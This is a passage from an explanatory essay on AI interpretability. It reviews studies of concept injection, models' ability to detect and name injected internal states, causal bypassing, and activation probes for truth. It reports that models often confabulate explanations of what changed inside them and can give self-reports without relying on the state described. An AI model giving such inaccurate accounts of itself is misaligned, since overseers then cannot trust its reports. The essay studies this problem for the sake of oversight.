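An explanation can correctly predict a model's answer and still describe the wrong method. Claude's explanation that it carries the 1 correctly predicts that it will answer 96 to 37 + 59. Only a question on which carrying and the model's actual method give different answers could show that the explanation is wrong. For a model that looks one digit ahead, 147 + 255 might be such a question. Counterfactual tests show which changes to a question affect the answer, but different internal methods can produce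 the same pattern of effects.

### Can a model report its own internal state?

If a model could reliably introspect, an examiner might be able to just ask it which premise its answer depended on. The evidence on introspection so far concerns much simpler reports.

One test is whether a model can predict its own behaviour. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* cites research by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on that same behaviour. This suggests that models have some access to information about themselves that outsiders lack.

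*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* uses another test, called concept injection. Researchers add a pattern of activity associated with a concept to the network and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. Nothing in the text reveals the change. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that in one case the researchers injected the concept of writing in capital letters, and the model described an "overly intense, high-volume concept".

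*A mechanistic study* avoids the problem of interpreting such descriptions. Its researchers injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or at none, and had the model name the position. These are averages over six ways of labelling the positions:

| Model | Named the right position (guessing among the ten: 10%) | Correctly said "none" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
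| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

The models didn't do well with random patterns of the same size, so they weren't just detecting any disturbance. Interfering with certain small groups of components affected whether a model reported a change and which position it named, which is good evidence that the reports depended on internal activity.

The figures may still overstate the models' ability, because the researchers used the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. Llama also often gave false alarms. When the positions were labelled with digits in shuffled order, it answered "none" in only 13 per cent of the trials where nothing had changed.

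Sometimes the signal is present but the model doesn't report it. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), "no" was initially the model's most likely answer whether or not an injection had occurred. After the researchers added an explanation of how a model might detect an injection, it detected 39.9 per cent of them, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 per cent. This is useful evidence that the model can access an internal state, but it also makes a plain "no" weak evidence that there is nothing to report.

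*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) provides the strongest evidence against taking such reports at face value. Models in this study could detect that something had changed, but often gave made-up answers about what it was, with "apple" as the most common wrong guess. They were much worse at naming the injected concept if the injection stopped before they replied. Injecting a concept tends to make a model talk about it anyway, which may explain some of the correct answers. The study compares the made-up answers with Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 account of people who confidently gave false reasons for their own choices.

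A report may also be accurate without depending on the state it describes. If a developer tells a model to be cautious, the model can report being cautious just by reading the instruction. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) calls this problem causal bypassing, a term from Morris and Plunkett. They argue that detecting an injection is the best existing test against it, because the injected concept has no direct connection to the idea of having received an injection. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that simple training on correct reports can bring the problem back by teaching the model to produce them without using the internal state.

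Reliable introspection would help an examiner most when several explanations fit the same answers. In the example of options A and B, a reliable report could show whether risk had influenced the model's recommendation. But a model that can detect an artificial concept may still be unable to identify the cause of an ordinary answer. To test a report about risk, researchers would have to change the model's internal representation of risk and see whether both the recommendation and the report changed.

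### Internal measurements can be inconsistent too

If answers and explanations are unreliable, researchers can try to measure what the network represents as true. They have found directions in activations that help separate true sentences from false ones. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether activation probes based on such directions respond sensibly to context. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and two 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, all small and old by current standards.

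In one example, the model reads that four children are playing in some water, then that the children are wet. The first sentence should make the second more probable. An unrelated sentence, or a string of random characters, should make no difference. The researchers divided the size of the irrelevant effect by the size of the relevant one:

error = |P(wet, after the unrelated sentence) − P(wet)| / [P(wet, after the relevant sentence) − P(wet)].

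Suppose the activation probe gives "the children are wet" a probability of 0.5 on its own, 0.9 after the sentence about water and 0.6 after an unrelated one. The error is the change after the unrelated sentence divided by the change after the sentence about water, which is 0.1/0.4, or 25 per cent. Schouten and colleagues found that irrelevant text often changed the results, and that the kinds of error depended on the model, the data and the layer of the network.

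Moving a premise along one of the directions changed where a related conclusion fell along it, so the directions seem to play some part in how the model draws inferences. But it is hard to show that they represent truth rather than something closely related. Schouten and colleagues cite critics who point out that an activation probe may instead track whether most people believe a sentence.

One popular method trains the activation probe without correct answers, by making the probabilities of a statement and its denial add up to 1. Other researchers use this same negation rule to test models' answers. A probe could satisfy the rule by tracking many things other than truth. For example, a probe that responded only to popular opinion could give "the bus is cheapest" a probability of 0.8 and its denial 0.2, even if the train were cheaper.

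If such a measurement conflicts with a model's answer, the measurement may be wrong. Researchers should check it much as an examiner checks an answer, by rewording the sentence, adding irrelevant text and trying cases where the truth differs from popular opinion. Planted false facts could supply some of those cases.
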